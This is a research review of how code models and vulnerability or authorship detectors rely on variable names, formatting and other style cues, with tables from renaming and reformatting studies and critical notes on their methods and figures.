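In one such error, GPT-3.5-turbo was given the start of the mean absolute deviation function under the name `even_odd_count`. The only line in the body stored the mean of the numbers in `even_count`. The model ignored that calculation and wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference. With neutral names, it completed the function correctly. Shen and colleagues picked this example from the failures, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

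### When the code already contains the answer

To test whether models use names even when they don't need them, Shen and colleagues added a control in which the surrounding code is enough to work out a variable's type. For example, if the code sets a variable to `[]` and then appends to it, the variable is a list whatever its name is. They chose 317 variables from 217 Python projects and removed type annotations and comments that would give the answer away. The models had to choose each variable's type from 15 options. The researchers changed only that variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a real name that suggests a different type.

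| Name of the variable | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5% | 82.6% | 90.2% |
| Neutral | 88.3% | 79.5% | 90.2% |
| Misleading | 89.0% | 84.9% | 87.4% |

None of the changes from the original score was statistically significant, and GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with misleading names. So these models don't follow a name regardless of what the code does, at least when the evidence is clear and nearby.

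But the control doesn't show why the results differed. It renamed a single variable, while the main experiments renamed every identifier that the snippet defined, so the effect could be smaller simply because fewer names changed. Many of the variables also had simple types that the models nearly always got right. A fairer comparison would also rename all the identifiers around the variable.

Another experiment suggests that names can mislead a model even when the code fully determines the answer. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked models to predict the exact output of short Python and JavaScript functions. They compared the results with those of 50 computer science students, who had done the same 20 tasks in an earlier study. The table shows the two strongest models. The other five scored below 16% on the original code, so their scores could not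 fall much.

| | Original | Uninformative | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Uninformative names made almost no difference to either model, but misleading names lowered their scores by 12 and 11 points. A false name may have more chances to interfere with predicting an output, which takes many steps, than with identifying a variable's type, which a single line can reveal. Both models are small and date from 2025. Le and colleagues also tested them on only 20 programs, and running each model with many different prompts doesn't make up for that.

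Students on average did only slightly worse with misleading names, and the most experienced did better. Le and colleagues take this as a sign that experts rely less on names and more on the code's structure. The improvement may be due to chance, though, because the most experienced group was only part of a sample of 50 students, and it would be surprising if misleading names helped.

### When a name is the only evidence

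In other tasks, names carry information that isn't available elsewhere. *CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested code search on 1,245 C and C++ functions from real projects. Each query was a description written by a language model that was told to leave out the identifiers. The researchers then replaced the names in the code with either neutral placeholders, such as `func_a` and `var_b`, or random names. The table shows how often two commercial models from 2024 ranked the correct function first.

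| What the function uses | Search model | Original | Neutral | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only standard types and functions | Voyage-code-3 | 81.0% | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| | OpenAI embedding | 71.7% | 59.9% | 48.9% |
| The project's own types | Voyage-code-3 | 85.9% | 68.2% | 56.8% |
| | OpenAI embedding | 71.9% | 25.0% | 19.2% |
| The project's own helper functions | Voyage-code-3 | 74.4% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
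| | OpenAI embedding | 66.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that search models rely heavily on names rather than on what the code does. The OpenAI model fits that description well, but Voyage-code-3 fits it less well because it lost only five points with neutral names on functions that use only the standard library.

The larger losses on functions with custom types are partly reasonable. If a function takes a parameter of type `Invoice`, the type's name may be the only clue to what the data represent. With the original names, Voyage-code-3 did better on these functions than on the simpler ones, so it was getting useful information from the names. This explains the losses in the last group less easily, because the table shows results for a setting that included the helper functions' code, from which a model could in principle have worked out what each helper did. But these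 snippets were about five times as long, which made that harder.

Simple word matching can't explain the original scores, because a traditional keyword search ranked the right function first for only 5% to 10% of the queries in these three groups. The newer models must therefore be connecting names with descriptions that use different words, for example by linking a function called `send_mail` with a request for code that delivers a message.

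Shen and colleagues measured the value of outside names in a more controlled way. They extended their main test by giving each function defined elsewhere a new local name in an extra line at the top of the snippet and using the new name from there on. Because the extra line might itself affect a model, they compared the result with code that had neutral local names and a similar block of dead code. Replacing the outside names reduced matching accuracy by a further 2.3 to 3.8 points. This probably underestimates the value of outside names, since each one still appeared once in the extra line.

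A vulnerability detector can do worse for the same legitimate reason without the name of a call such as `av_malloc`. But the calls that Rahman and colleagues inserted never ran, so they could not have been relevant to the flaw.

### How good names help

Descriptive names can help a model recognise useful code. In *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve programming problems with an example in the prompt. For contest problems, the example was a correct solution to the same problem, so the model only had to recognise and reuse it. The researchers then changed the variable names in the example. The table shows the share of 362 Python problems that each of three models solved.

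| Variable names in the example | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 38.4% | 39.8% | 55.3% |
| Original | 86.5% | 78.5% | 98.6% |
| New, short and descriptive | 86.2% | 77.9% | 98.6% |
| Numbered placeholders | 63.0% | 61.9% | 93.1% |
| Common names unrelated to their purpose | 60.5% | 56.1% | 85.6% |

New descriptive names worked as well as the original ones, which shows that changing the names did no harm in itself. Most renaming studies lack this valuable control. Placeholders, which removed the names' meaning, lowered the scores, and unrelated names lowered them a little more. When Li and colleagues replaced the function names with placeholders too, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell to 55.5%, 31 points below its score with the original names.

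The strongest model depended on names the least. Qwen2.5-32B lost 5.5 points when variables were given numbered names, whereas a smaller model from the same family lost 23.5. Both models are from 2024. The prompt contained the answer, so the results reflect the models' ability to recognise a solution more than their ability to analyse code.

Li and colleagues conclude that models benefit mainly from names with a clear meaning, but their second set of tasks supports this less well. In these tasks, models wrote missing functions for real projects, with related code from the same project as examples. All four models tested did worse with short descriptive names than with numbered placeholders. GPT-4o-mini solved 27.9% of the tasks with descriptive names, 31.7% with placeholders and 37.9% with the original names. New code in a real project has to fit existing functions and variables, so a sensible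 name that differs from the project's own could be worse than an obviously artificial one. If so, the original names also help because they match the rest of the project, not only because of their meaning.

People benefit from good names too. The least experienced students in Le and colleagues' study scored 34.2% on the original code and 26.7% when the names were uninformative, a larger drop than either of the two strongest models had.

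### When hiding names improves the result

Names can be informative on average and still cause many errors. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance*, Neumüller, Boll and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 whether Java methods from real open-source projects implement particular algorithms, such as binary search or bubble sort. They repeated the test with random names in place of the originals.

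| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.60 → 0.65 | 0.92 → 0.88 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.67 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.79 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.59 → 0.76 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.67 → 0.77 |

Hiding the names raised precision by 5 to 17 points. Recall fell by 4 points for GPT-4o mini and 5 for Mixtral. The paper's text reports a drop for all three models, but its table shows Llama's recall rising by 4 points. The models still recognised most of the implementations, so they cannot have relied on names alone.

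Neumüller and colleagues suggest that the original names had caused false alarms. For example, a method called `sort` might use some other sorting algorithm, and a model that relies on the name would wrongly report bubble sort. Another possibility is that removing the names made the models less likely to report any algorithm, whether or not it was there, which would also raise precision and lower recall. But that alone would probably not have raised F1 by as much as 10 points, because the researchers had already chosen the cutoff that gave each model its best F1 on the original code.

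The dataset may exaggerate the benefit of hiding names. Text patterns were used to find methods that might implement each function, and people then checked them by hand. The search probably collected many methods that look or sound like the algorithm but don't implement it. Such methods are rarer in ordinary code, so hiding names might help less there.

The same study shows why a model would learn to use names. A filter that looked only for typical words, such as `bubble` or `transpose`, kept 96% of the real implementations while discarding 72% of all methods. However, only 13% of the methods it kept were real implementations, so names helped narrow the search but weren't enough to make the final decision.

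### Models released in 2026

In the clearest renaming tests on models from 2026, the models write, repair or reconstruct code rather than label it. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that can search files, edit them and run programs. The models included GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The agents had to fix real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 tasks from public Python projects.

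For each project, the researchers reworded the bug report, renamed files and identifiers, reordered definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without fixing it. The renaming was consistent across the project, so if `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, other names containing `Query` would change to match. With all four changes, the share of bugs fixed fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, depending on the model. When the researchers tried the changes one at a time, renaming lowered the share the most.

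A further test suggests the agents had partly memorised the original projects. On bugs reported after the models' release, the same four changes did not lower the success rate. If the new names had made the code harder to understand or misled the agents, the success rate should have fallen on those bugs too. Chen and colleagues also asked the models about the SWE-bench tasks before showing them any code. For more than 65% of the tasks, each model recalled details that weren't in the prompt, such as the name of a file that needed fixing.

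This shortcut differs from the one in Rahman and colleagues' study, because CodeBERT had linked certain names with a label, whereas the agents had linked them with particular projects and bugs. Results on the new bugs also show that an agent can recover from the loss of familiar names, although it needs more steps. On SWE-bench, more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the project. A classifier that reads a function once and returns a label cannot explore the project to make up for the lost names.

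The contrast between random and targeted names persists in newer models. *NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents using a Qwen-3.5 model wrote insecure code much more often when names in the surrounding code suggested an insecure choice than when the names were random or neutral.

A model may also repeat a false name even when it has worked out what the code does. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a JavaScript program that simulates forces between points, with some names changed to their opposites. For example, the force that pushes points apart was called `attraction`. When the code was readable, the model corrected the wrong names in every test, though each test ran only once.

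The result was different when Guzmán Lorenzo scrambled the program and asked the model to reconstruct it. The model kept the wrong names in all eight standard runs, and in all five runs with a second program, which finds paths. In 15 of 17 runs on the first program, it used a wrong name in the code but correctly described the operation in a comment. When asked to write a fresh version, it kept the wrong names in only one of five runs on the first program and none on the second. The model may have treated the names as part of the original text it was supposed to recover, which is a defensible reading of the task. Two programs are too few to show how often this happens, but the results do show that a false name in a model's output doesn't prove the model misunderstood the code.

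## How much do models depend on formatting and other style cues?

Reformatting a C program changes its spaces and line breaks but not its names or statements. In *Broken Promises*, Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023) used an automatic formatter on the functions for testing two vulnerability detectors built on language models. The balanced accuracy of both detectors fell from above 93% on the original functions to about 59% on the reformatted ones. Guessing would give 50%.

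### How style reaches the prediction

Imgrund and colleagues start from a simple causal diagram. A piece of code contains causal features, which determine whether it is vulnerable, and artifacts, which don't. Both shape the model's internal representation of the code, and the prediction depends on that representation:

- code → causal features → representation → prediction
- code → artifacts → representation → prediction

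A change to the artifacts can therefore change the prediction even if the causal features stay the same. The paper names three sources of bias:

- **Coding style.** Many projects format their code automatically, so layout differs from one project to another.
- **Control flow.** Some projects prefer long chains of small functions that call one another, while others don't.
- **Naming.** Projects have their own naming conventions.

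All three can correlate with the label if some projects supply more vulnerable functions than others. Imgrund and colleagues call the artifacts confounders, but in causal inference a confounder is usually a common cause of two other things. The project itself, which the diagram omits, fits that definition better because it influences both the style of the code and the share of vulnerable functions.

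For example, one function in the PHP engine takes a value from a table and converts it to a number without checking its type, which is a real flaw. The vulnerability detector LineVul correctly flagged the function but highlighted a harmless line that creates a three-by-three matrix of zeros. The tokens with the most attention in that line included `float`, `{{` and `}}`. In the training data, these occurred together 198 times in vulnerable functions and 67 times in safe ones.

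The association is stronger than it looks because the version of the BigVul dataset used here has about 13 safe functions for every vulnerable one. If each occurrence is a separate function, the combination was about 39 times as common among vulnerable functions as among safe ones. But it appeared in fewer than 1% of the vulnerable functions, so it can explain very few of LineVul's correct answers.

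When Imgrund and colleagues reformatted this function and disguised its numbers, LineVul classified it as safe, although the flaw was still there. They made both changes at once, so the example doesn't show which one mattered. The rewriting also wasn't quite faithful, because it turned each zero into `0o0`, Python's notation for zero in base eight, which C compilers of the time would have rejected.

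### The confounding effect

To measure the influence of artifacts across a whole test set, Imgrund and colleagues compare a model's score on the original functions with its average over several differently styled versions. They call the relative change the confounding effect:

c = (Σₐ P(a) × M(a) − M(original)) / M(original)

Here M is the balanced accuracy, a is one version of the test set, and P(a) is the weight of that version. The weights add up to 1 and come from a generative language model, which estimates how likely the code in each version is, so versions that resemble ordinary code count for more. If c is zero, the weighted average matches the original score.

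The paper calls the averaged score causal accuracy. For CodeT5+, a language model from 2023 that Imgrund and colleagues fine-tuned as a detector, balanced accuracy was 94.62% and causal accuracy 59.09%:

c = (59.09 − 94.62) / 94.62 ≈ −38%

For the graph-based detector ReVeal, the figures were 63.57% and 64.18%:

c = (64.18 − 63.57) / 63.57 ≈ +1%

Imgrund and colleagues averaged the predictions for each function across versions and then scored the averaged predictions, so mistakes on single versions can cancel out. This is how ReVeal could reach 64.18% without scoring above 63.62% on any one version. An unweighted average of the scores on the nine rewritten versions would be 58.9% for ReVeal and 53.8% for CodeT5+, giving confounding effects of about −7% and −43%. CodeT5+ still does far worse by this measure, but ReVeal no longer looks immune.

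The measure also makes detectors with different starting scores hard to compare, because a detector that only guesses still has a balanced accuracy of about 50%. Dropping to pure guessing would have given CodeT5+ a confounding effect of −47%, but ReVeal only −21%. CodeT5+ actually lost about 80% of its advantage over guessing.

### What each rewriting did

Imgrund and colleagues tested five detectors on BigVul. CodeT5+ and LineVul are transformers that take code as text. ReVeal and CGIN are graph-based, and CGIN is designed to separate causal parts of the graph from irrelevant ones. StackLSTM is an older type of network that processes tokens one at a time and has an added memory.

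The researchers made three kinds of changes to the test functions:

- **Formatting.** They applied the published styles of four projects: Chromium, Google, LLVM and Mozilla.
- **"Uglification".** They deleted the comments, gave each variable a random name of twelve letters and formatted the result.
- **Obfuscation.** They deleted comments, renamed variables and functions at random, added unnecessary statements and function definitions, and rewrote numbers in other notations.

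They also made versions without unneeded white space. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent for the main versions.

| Test functions | CodeT5+ | LineVul | ReVeal | CGIN | StackLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6 | 93.1 | 63.6 | 61.6 | 62.8 |
| Four standard styles | 59.0–59.2 | 57.7–59.0 | 63.4–63.6 | 60.4–63.4 | 62.8 |
| Uglified | 50.7 | 50.4 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 61.0 |
| Obfuscated | 53.6 | 52.1 | 50.5 | 59.4 | 50.7 |
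| Obfuscated, then formatted | 37.1 | 40.6 | 50.5 | 56.1 | 50.7 |

The choice of style hardly affected the two transformers. The four styles differ in details such as the placement of braces, yet CodeT5+ scored within 0.2 points of 59% on all of them. This suggests the models had not learned to associate one of these styles with vulnerable code. They had probably relied on some difference between the original layouts of vulnerable and safe functions, which any uniform formatting would remove. Separate counts of missed flaws and false alarms would help to check this by showing whether the formatted functions all looked vulnerable to the models or all looked safe, but Imgrund and colleagues report only the balanced accuracy.

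Uglification lowered the transformers' scores by another seven to nine points. The test both randomized names and removed comments, so either change could have caused the drop. It also brought the scores close to 50%, so they had little room to fall further. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much the models relied on names. Rahman and colleagues tested names separately and found that misleading ones did far more harm than random ones. The corresponding test for layout would format safe functions like typical vulnerable ones, and vice versa.

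CodeT5+ scored 37.1% on functions that were obfuscated and then formatted. Losing a cue can't explain a score that low, because a detector with no useful information should score about 50%. The model flagged safe functions more often than vulnerable ones, by about 26 percentage points. The rewriting may have affected the two classes differently, introducing a new cue that misled the model. The paper's largest figure, a distortion of "up to 60%", seems to come from these obfuscated and formatted functions.

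The graph-based detectors kept their scores on reformatted code because a parser discards spaces and line breaks before it builds the graph, so reformatting barely changes their input. This protects them from shortcuts based on formatting, but it doesn't show that they had learned to find flaws. When obfuscation changed the graph, ReVeal did no better than guessing. Das and colleagues also found that adding a harmless condition could lower a graph-based detector's recall by 29 points.

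Imgrund and colleagues argue that graph-based models are better suited to real-world code, but they report testing only LineVul on outside data. Its balanced accuracy on functions from Chromium and Debian was 50%. A detector that relied on a quirk of BigVul's layout would probably fail this way, though unfamiliar kinds of flaw could also have contributed. ReVeal might have done better, but it scored only 64% on BigVul itself, so it was unlikely to be useful on other data.

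### Finding the faulty line

Reformatting the code did much less harm when the models had to locate the flaw. In this test, a model ranks the lines of a function already known to be vulnerable. CodeT5+ ranked a faulty line first in 38.7% of functions with the original layout and in 40.9% to 44.8% with the four standard styles. LineVul's rate fell from 40.3% to between 35.9% and 38.7%. A random ranking would put a faulty line first in 26% to 29% of functions.

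These differences are small in absolute terms. All the models' percentages are multiples of 1/181, which suggests that the test covered 181 functions. If so, LineVul's loss is three to eight functions.

Imgrund and colleagues take the result as a sign that CodeT5+ attends to the right parts of the code but makes the wrong predictions from them. However, their line rankings may mostly reflect what the model learned before it was trained on vulnerability labels. They ranked lines by adding up the attention each line's tokens received in the network's first layer, long before the model produces its prediction. CodeT5+ also ranked a faulty line first in exactly 38.7% of functions whether they had trained it on original, uniformly formatted or pre-tokenised code, so fine-tuning seems to have changed the rankings very little.

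Adding up attention over each line also favours long lines, because they contain more tokens. Ranking lines by length alone would show how much of the advantage over random order comes from line length.

### Where did the layout cue come from?

*Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) later narrowed the cue down to the spaces at the start and end of each line, which are mostly indentation. The study had obtained an F1 of only 0.27 for LineVul, compared with the published 0.91. To find out why, the researchers applied their own data preparation steps to LineVul's original version of BigVul, then retrained LineVul and UniXcoder on the result. The table shows the F1 scores.

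| Preparation of the data | LineVul | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Remove blank lines | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Remove comments | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Trim spaces at the start and end of each line | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Comments made little difference, even though Al Debeyan and colleagues found that comment lines contributed to 39% of LineVul's correct detections. Trimming spaces cut LineVul's score by more than half.

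The models in this experiment were both trained and tested on trimmed code, and their scores stayed low. Trimming had therefore removed something that helped to predict the label. The formatting test doesn't support the same conclusion, because Imgrund and colleagues' detectors might have failed only because reformatted code differed from the code they were trained on.

Indentation could be legitimate evidence if it helped a small model work out which statements belong to which loop. In C, though, braces usually carry the same information, so it is hard to see why removing the indentation would cut a detector's score by more than half. *Multitask-based Evaluation* attributes the drop to transformers attending to every token, even those without meaning. This explains how a model can use spaces, but not why spaces would help it predict which functions are vulnerable.

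The cue seems to be specific to BigVul rather than a reflection of real coding style. BigVul takes its safe functions from the same commits as its vulnerable ones, so both classes come from the same projects, and often the same files, where developers would normally have indented them alike. Differences between projects could provide a weak clue, but probably not enough for a balanced accuracy of 93%. Risse and Böhme found that adding white space changed the accuracy of six transformers on Devign by about one point or less. Adding white space is a milder change than reformatting, but the result suggests that the extreme sensitivity to layout is not a general property of transformers.

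The most likely source is a difference in how the dataset's builders, or somebody who processed the data later, extracted and stored the two classes. If one class lost its indentation or gained extra spaces, a model could learn to recognise it without analysing the code. A result from *Broken Promises* fits this explanation. A version of LineVul trained on uniformly formatted code scored 84% on the original functions but only about 68% on formatted ones, even though the formatted ones were more like its training data. Something in the original layouts must have helped it separate the classes.

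Neither paper compares the white space of vulnerable and safe functions directly, so this remains an inference. A simple check would be to train a classifier only on the number of spaces at the start of each line. If it scored close to LineVul, layout alone could explain LineVul's score.

Risse and colleagues' word-count baseline reached an F1 of 0.86 on BigVul without any information about word order, so one might expect LineVul and UniXcoder to do about as well on trimmed code, but they did worse. The two studies may have used different versions of the dataset, or the baseline may have preserved some of the spacing when it split text into words. If neither is true, BigVul's vocabulary must contain strong clues that the two transformers failed to learn after trimming.

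Problems of this kind spread easily because later studies reuse both the data and the way it was prepared. *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair* (2026) makes this point about collections built from security patches and advises caution with results from BigVul. Even data from real projects and real CVEs can give unrealistic test results. According to Nong and colleagues, models trained on data like BigVul lose more than half their performance in a realistic setting.

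### Using style on purpose

The *VulStyle* detector is based on the opposite view, that style can be good evidence of a vulnerability. Help Net Security's *Can your coding style predict whether your code is vulnerable?* sums up the premise as "risky habits cluster". For example, a programmer who handles buffers inconsistently in one function may do the same in others. If the link between style and vulnerability holds in new projects as well as in the training data, a model that uses it isn't taking a shortcut.

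VulStyle's style features are types of node in the syntax tree, such as `if` statements, conditional expressions, pointer types and variable declarations, rather than the layout that Imgrund and colleagues changed. Reformatting the code would leave them almost unchanged. Some are hardly matters of personal style, since a function that uses many pointers and arrays has more opportunities for memory errors, whoever wrote it. In this respect they resemble the code measurements that Weissberg and colleagues used.

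The detector is a transformer with 125 million parameters, about the size of CodeBERT. It was trained first on 4.9 million functions and then on five labelled datasets. The table compares its F1, in per cent, with those of two older models. The last column gives the F1 of a detector that flags every function, calculated from the number of vulnerable functions in each test set.

| Dataset | CodeBERT | UniXcoder | VulStyle | Flag everything |
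|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 56.9 | 58.2 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| BigVul | 83.8 | 89.1 | 95.1 | 6.0 |
| ReVeal | 42.3 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 18.7 |
| VulDeePecker | 93.2 | 93.4 | 93.6 | 11.5 |
| DiverseVul | 28.6 | 31.8 | 31.2 | 10.9 |

VulStyle beats these two models by less than half a point of F1 on VulDeePecker, not by the four to five points the paper claims. The paper gives VulStyle's F1 as 97.8%, which is higher than both its precision and its recall. This is impossible, because F1 is an average of the two. The counts of right and wrong answers give an F1 of 93.6%. VulStyle's other gains are modest, except on BigVul.

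BigVul is a poor dataset for testing how useful coding style is, because the layout of its code already helps predict the label. VulStyle receives the source text as well as the style features, so it could use the same spaces that LineVul uses. Testing it on trimmed or reformatted code would show how much of the 95% depends on those spaces.

The researchers trained reduced versions of the detector on BigVul to measure what the style features contributed. Without style features or the syntax tree, the detector's F1 was 47%. Adding only the tree raised it to 59%, adding only the style features raised it to 61%, and adding both raised it to 95%. The paper concludes that the two kinds of information complement each other.

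This conclusion is doubtful because the reduced version scored so low to begin with. CodeBERT has a similar design and also receives only the code, yet it scored 84% in the same paper. Something other than the missing features must have lowered the reduced version's score, perhaps its training. The style features are also largely a selection from the same syntax tree, so it is surprising that the combination scored 34 points higher than either addition alone. A fairer test would add the style features to a version that matches CodeBERT and measure the gain.

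The experiments also do not rule out that the detector recognises projects instead of risky habits. A project's preferred constructs appear in its syntax trees, just as its naming conventions appear in its variables. None of the tests kept whole projects out of the training data, so VulStyle could have relied on such clues. The paper mentions that style features helped most in repositories with many developers or uneven code quality, but gives no figures for individual repositories. On BigVul, project identity alone is unlikely to explain a score of 95%, because the safe functions come from the same projects. On other datasets, the gains are small enough that project identity could plausibly explain them.

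The claim that the detector is hard to fool is also untested. The paper argues that an attacker would have to change a program's tokens, structure and style together, and describes a case in which VulStyle keeps working after a change of style while other models get worse. But it acknowledges that it includes no experiment with automatic rewriting. Help Net Security points out that an attacker could run the code through a formatter, rename its variables and restructure its expressions to see whether the detector still works.

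The premise about risky habits concerns individual programmers, but none of the tests used information about who wrote each function, which version histories often record. Researchers could compare programmers on the same project to see whether the style of someone's earlier code predicts flaws in their later code, after allowing for the length and difficulty of the functions. Project identity could not explain a positive result, since it would be the same for everyone compared.

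## What counts as an artifact when style is the thing to be detected?

A vulnerability detector should usually ignore layout and naming, but authorship attribution and the detection of machine-written code depend on them. Authorship attribution usually means picking a program's author from a list of candidates. Two writers can produce programs that behave identically, so a classifier that ignored style would have little evidence to use. Semantics-preserving transformations are a weaker test here because reformatting a file can remove real evidence about its author, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

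A stylistic feature can still be an artifact if it identifies the dataset rather than the writer. If all the human code in a dataset came from a project that indents with tabs, and all the machine code came from a model that indents with spaces, the rule "tabs mean human" would fail on human code indented with spaces. Because the same correlation can be spurious for one purpose and valid for another, Arp and colleagues recommend that researchers define a classifier's objective in advance and check whether what it has learned fits that objective.

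### Contest templates

Their own experiment on authorship, published before today's language models, used 1,632 C++ files from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming contest. The files came from 204 contestants who had each solved the same eight problems, so a classifier could not identify authors by what their programs did.

Unused template code remains another shortcut in data from programming contests. Contestants have limited time, so most of them paste a personal template of ready-made code into every file in case they need it. Often they don't, and the unused code stays in the file. A classifier can then identify the author of a new file by recognising a block of text from that person's other files in the training data.

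Arp and colleagues wrote a tool that deletes unused code and applied it to two leading attribution methods. When they deleted the unused code from the test files only, the accuracy of both methods fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% below its original level for one method and 7% for the other.

The 48% loss measures how much the original classifiers depended on the unused code, though some of it may have come from test files looking unfamiliar without that code. The 6% to 7% loss measures how much accuracy drops when the code is never available. The files therefore contained plenty of other clues to who wrote them, but the original classifiers had learned to rely on the easiest one. Those classifiers would still do badly on a program without a template, but their large loss doesn't show that attribution by style is impossible.

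Researchers could measure a classifier's dependence on templates more directly by putting one contestant's unused template into another contestant's file. A classifier that relied on templates would attribute the file to the template's owner, whereas one that was only disrupted by the change would attribute it to contestants at random.

Even the retrained classifiers may have recognised copied text. The tool deletes only unused code, so it would keep a helper function that a contestant pastes into every file and calls.

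Whether the template is an artifact depends on the purpose. It would be excellent evidence for a contest organiser who suspects one person of entering under two names, but useless for linking a contestant to code written at work, where nobody pastes in a contest template.

### How much of the difference is layout?

Studies of machine-written code seem to disagree about the value of layout. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) on measurements of layout, naming and program structure. Its F1 was 0.971 on 100,000 test samples. A second detector, which used CodeBERT's representation of the code, reached 0.965. The random forest's most informative features included the average numbers of leading spaces and tabs per line and the share of blank lines.

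This ranking measures how much each feature helped the trees separate the two classes when all the other features were available. It doesn't measure how well layout would perform alone, or how much worse the detector would perform without it. Nirob and colleagues tested neither, and they didn't reformat the test code.

Some of these features aren't purely stylistic either. Most of the samples are in Python, where indentation is part of the syntax, so a program written as methods inside a class has more leading spaces than the same steps written as a plain script.

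Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested layout on its own in *From Tokens to Files*. They took files from public repositories and had one language model describe each file in a specification. A second model then wrote a new file from the specification without access to the original. The models used to write the new files were from 2026 and included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Other test files mixed human and machine code, such as files that a person had started and a model had completed.

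Their detector uses two versions of one small language model, the first trained further on machine-written files and the second on human-written ones. Each token x gets the score

s = log p(x | earlier tokens, machine version) − log p(x | earlier tokens, human version)

A token's score is positive when the machine version assigns the token a higher probability, and the file's score is the average over all its tokens.

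Xu and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, and the measure doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a file.

For comparison, they trained a simple linear model on nine features of white space and line count. The table shows its results and those of the full detector before and after they erased the formatting. To erase it, they deleted all indentation and blank lines and reduced every run of spaces to a single space.

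| Test files | White space only | Full detector | Full detector, formatting erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from a specification | 0.650 | 0.964 | 0.925 |
| Same, by models not used in training | 0.643 | 0.968 | 0.941 |
| Rewritten with the original in view | 0.666 | 0.972 | 0.914 |
| Human start, machine completion | 0.539 | 0.711 | 0.675 |
| Human file with machine refactoring | 0.600 | 0.810 | 0.741 |
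| Human file with gaps filled by a model | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.619 |
| Average | 0.600 | 0.838 | 0.802 |

White space alone ranked a machine-written file above a human-written one in 60% of random pairs, a weak but real signal. Erasing all formatting lowered the full detector's performance by 3.5 points on average, so most of that performance came from something other than formatting.

The 0.60 that Xu and colleagues call a ceiling for explanations based on formatting is closer to a floor because, as they acknowledge, combinations of decision trees could extract more from the same nine features. They also report only AUROC for the erased files, which can hide large losses at the strict thresholds a real detector would need.

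These results don't contradict those of Nirob and colleagues, who found that layout was informative alongside many other features but never measured how much it contributed. The two studies also used different models and data. A random forest can combine features in ways that a linear model can't. On Nirob and colleagues' data, even a linear model given all the features reached an AUROC of 0.953, so those data were easier to classify in general.

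Nirob and colleagues probably used contest-style code. They credit their data to *Droid*, a large collection of human-written and machine-generated code, but their 600,000 mostly Python samples match the training and validation data of a research competition, SemEval-2026 Task 13. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes those data as solutions to algorithmic problems. People write such solutions in a hurry, while repository code has often been through a formatter and a reviewer. Human and model code may therefore differ more in layout in contests than in repositories.

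Another result suggests that much of the signal is specific to particular datasets. None of the detectors that Xu and colleagues trained on their own data had an AUROC above 0.725 on *Droid*'s data. After training on *Droid*'s examples, several exceeded 0.99. Xu and colleagues conclude that most of what separates the classes in *Droid* is specific to how the dataset was made. But the extra training also taught the detectors about unfamiliar kinds of code and older models, which may explain some of the improvement. The obvious next experiment is to train a random forest on white space alone and test it on both datasets.

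### What happens on unfamiliar kinds of code

*Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025) trained the same detector on one kind of code at a time. The table shows the detector's weighted F1 in per cent, which is the average of the F1 for human code and the F1 for machine code, weighted by their shares of the data.

| Training data | General software | Contest problems | Research code |
|---|---|---|---|
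| General software | 99.3 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| Contest problems | 49.6 | 98.3 | 60.8 |
| Research code | 47.0 | 48.0 | 72.6 |
| All three | 99.2 | 98.2 | 87.6 |

A detector that was almost perfect on contest solutions was close to guessing on general software, and going from general software to contest solutions was nearly as bad. Changing the programming language did less harm. A detector trained only on C and C++ scored 96.6% on C# and 74.5% on Python.

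*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a larger collection from some of the same researchers, gave a similar result. The researchers trained detectors on contest-style code in three languages. The average macro F1 across all detectors, which weights the human and machine classes equally, was 0.63 on familiar languages and kinds of code. It fell to 0.42 when only the language was new and to 0.20 when only the kind of code was new.

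A score of 0.20 is worse than guessing, which scores 0.46 on the full test set. About 78% of the test samples are human-written, so labelling everything "machine-written" gives a macro F1 of 0.18. Six of the nine simple models scored exactly that. The fine-tuned language models did little better, at 0.26 to 0.34. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no training on the dataset, scored 0.62 on a 5% sample when asked to reason step by step. The other detectors seem to have learned something from contest code that was wrong elsewhere.

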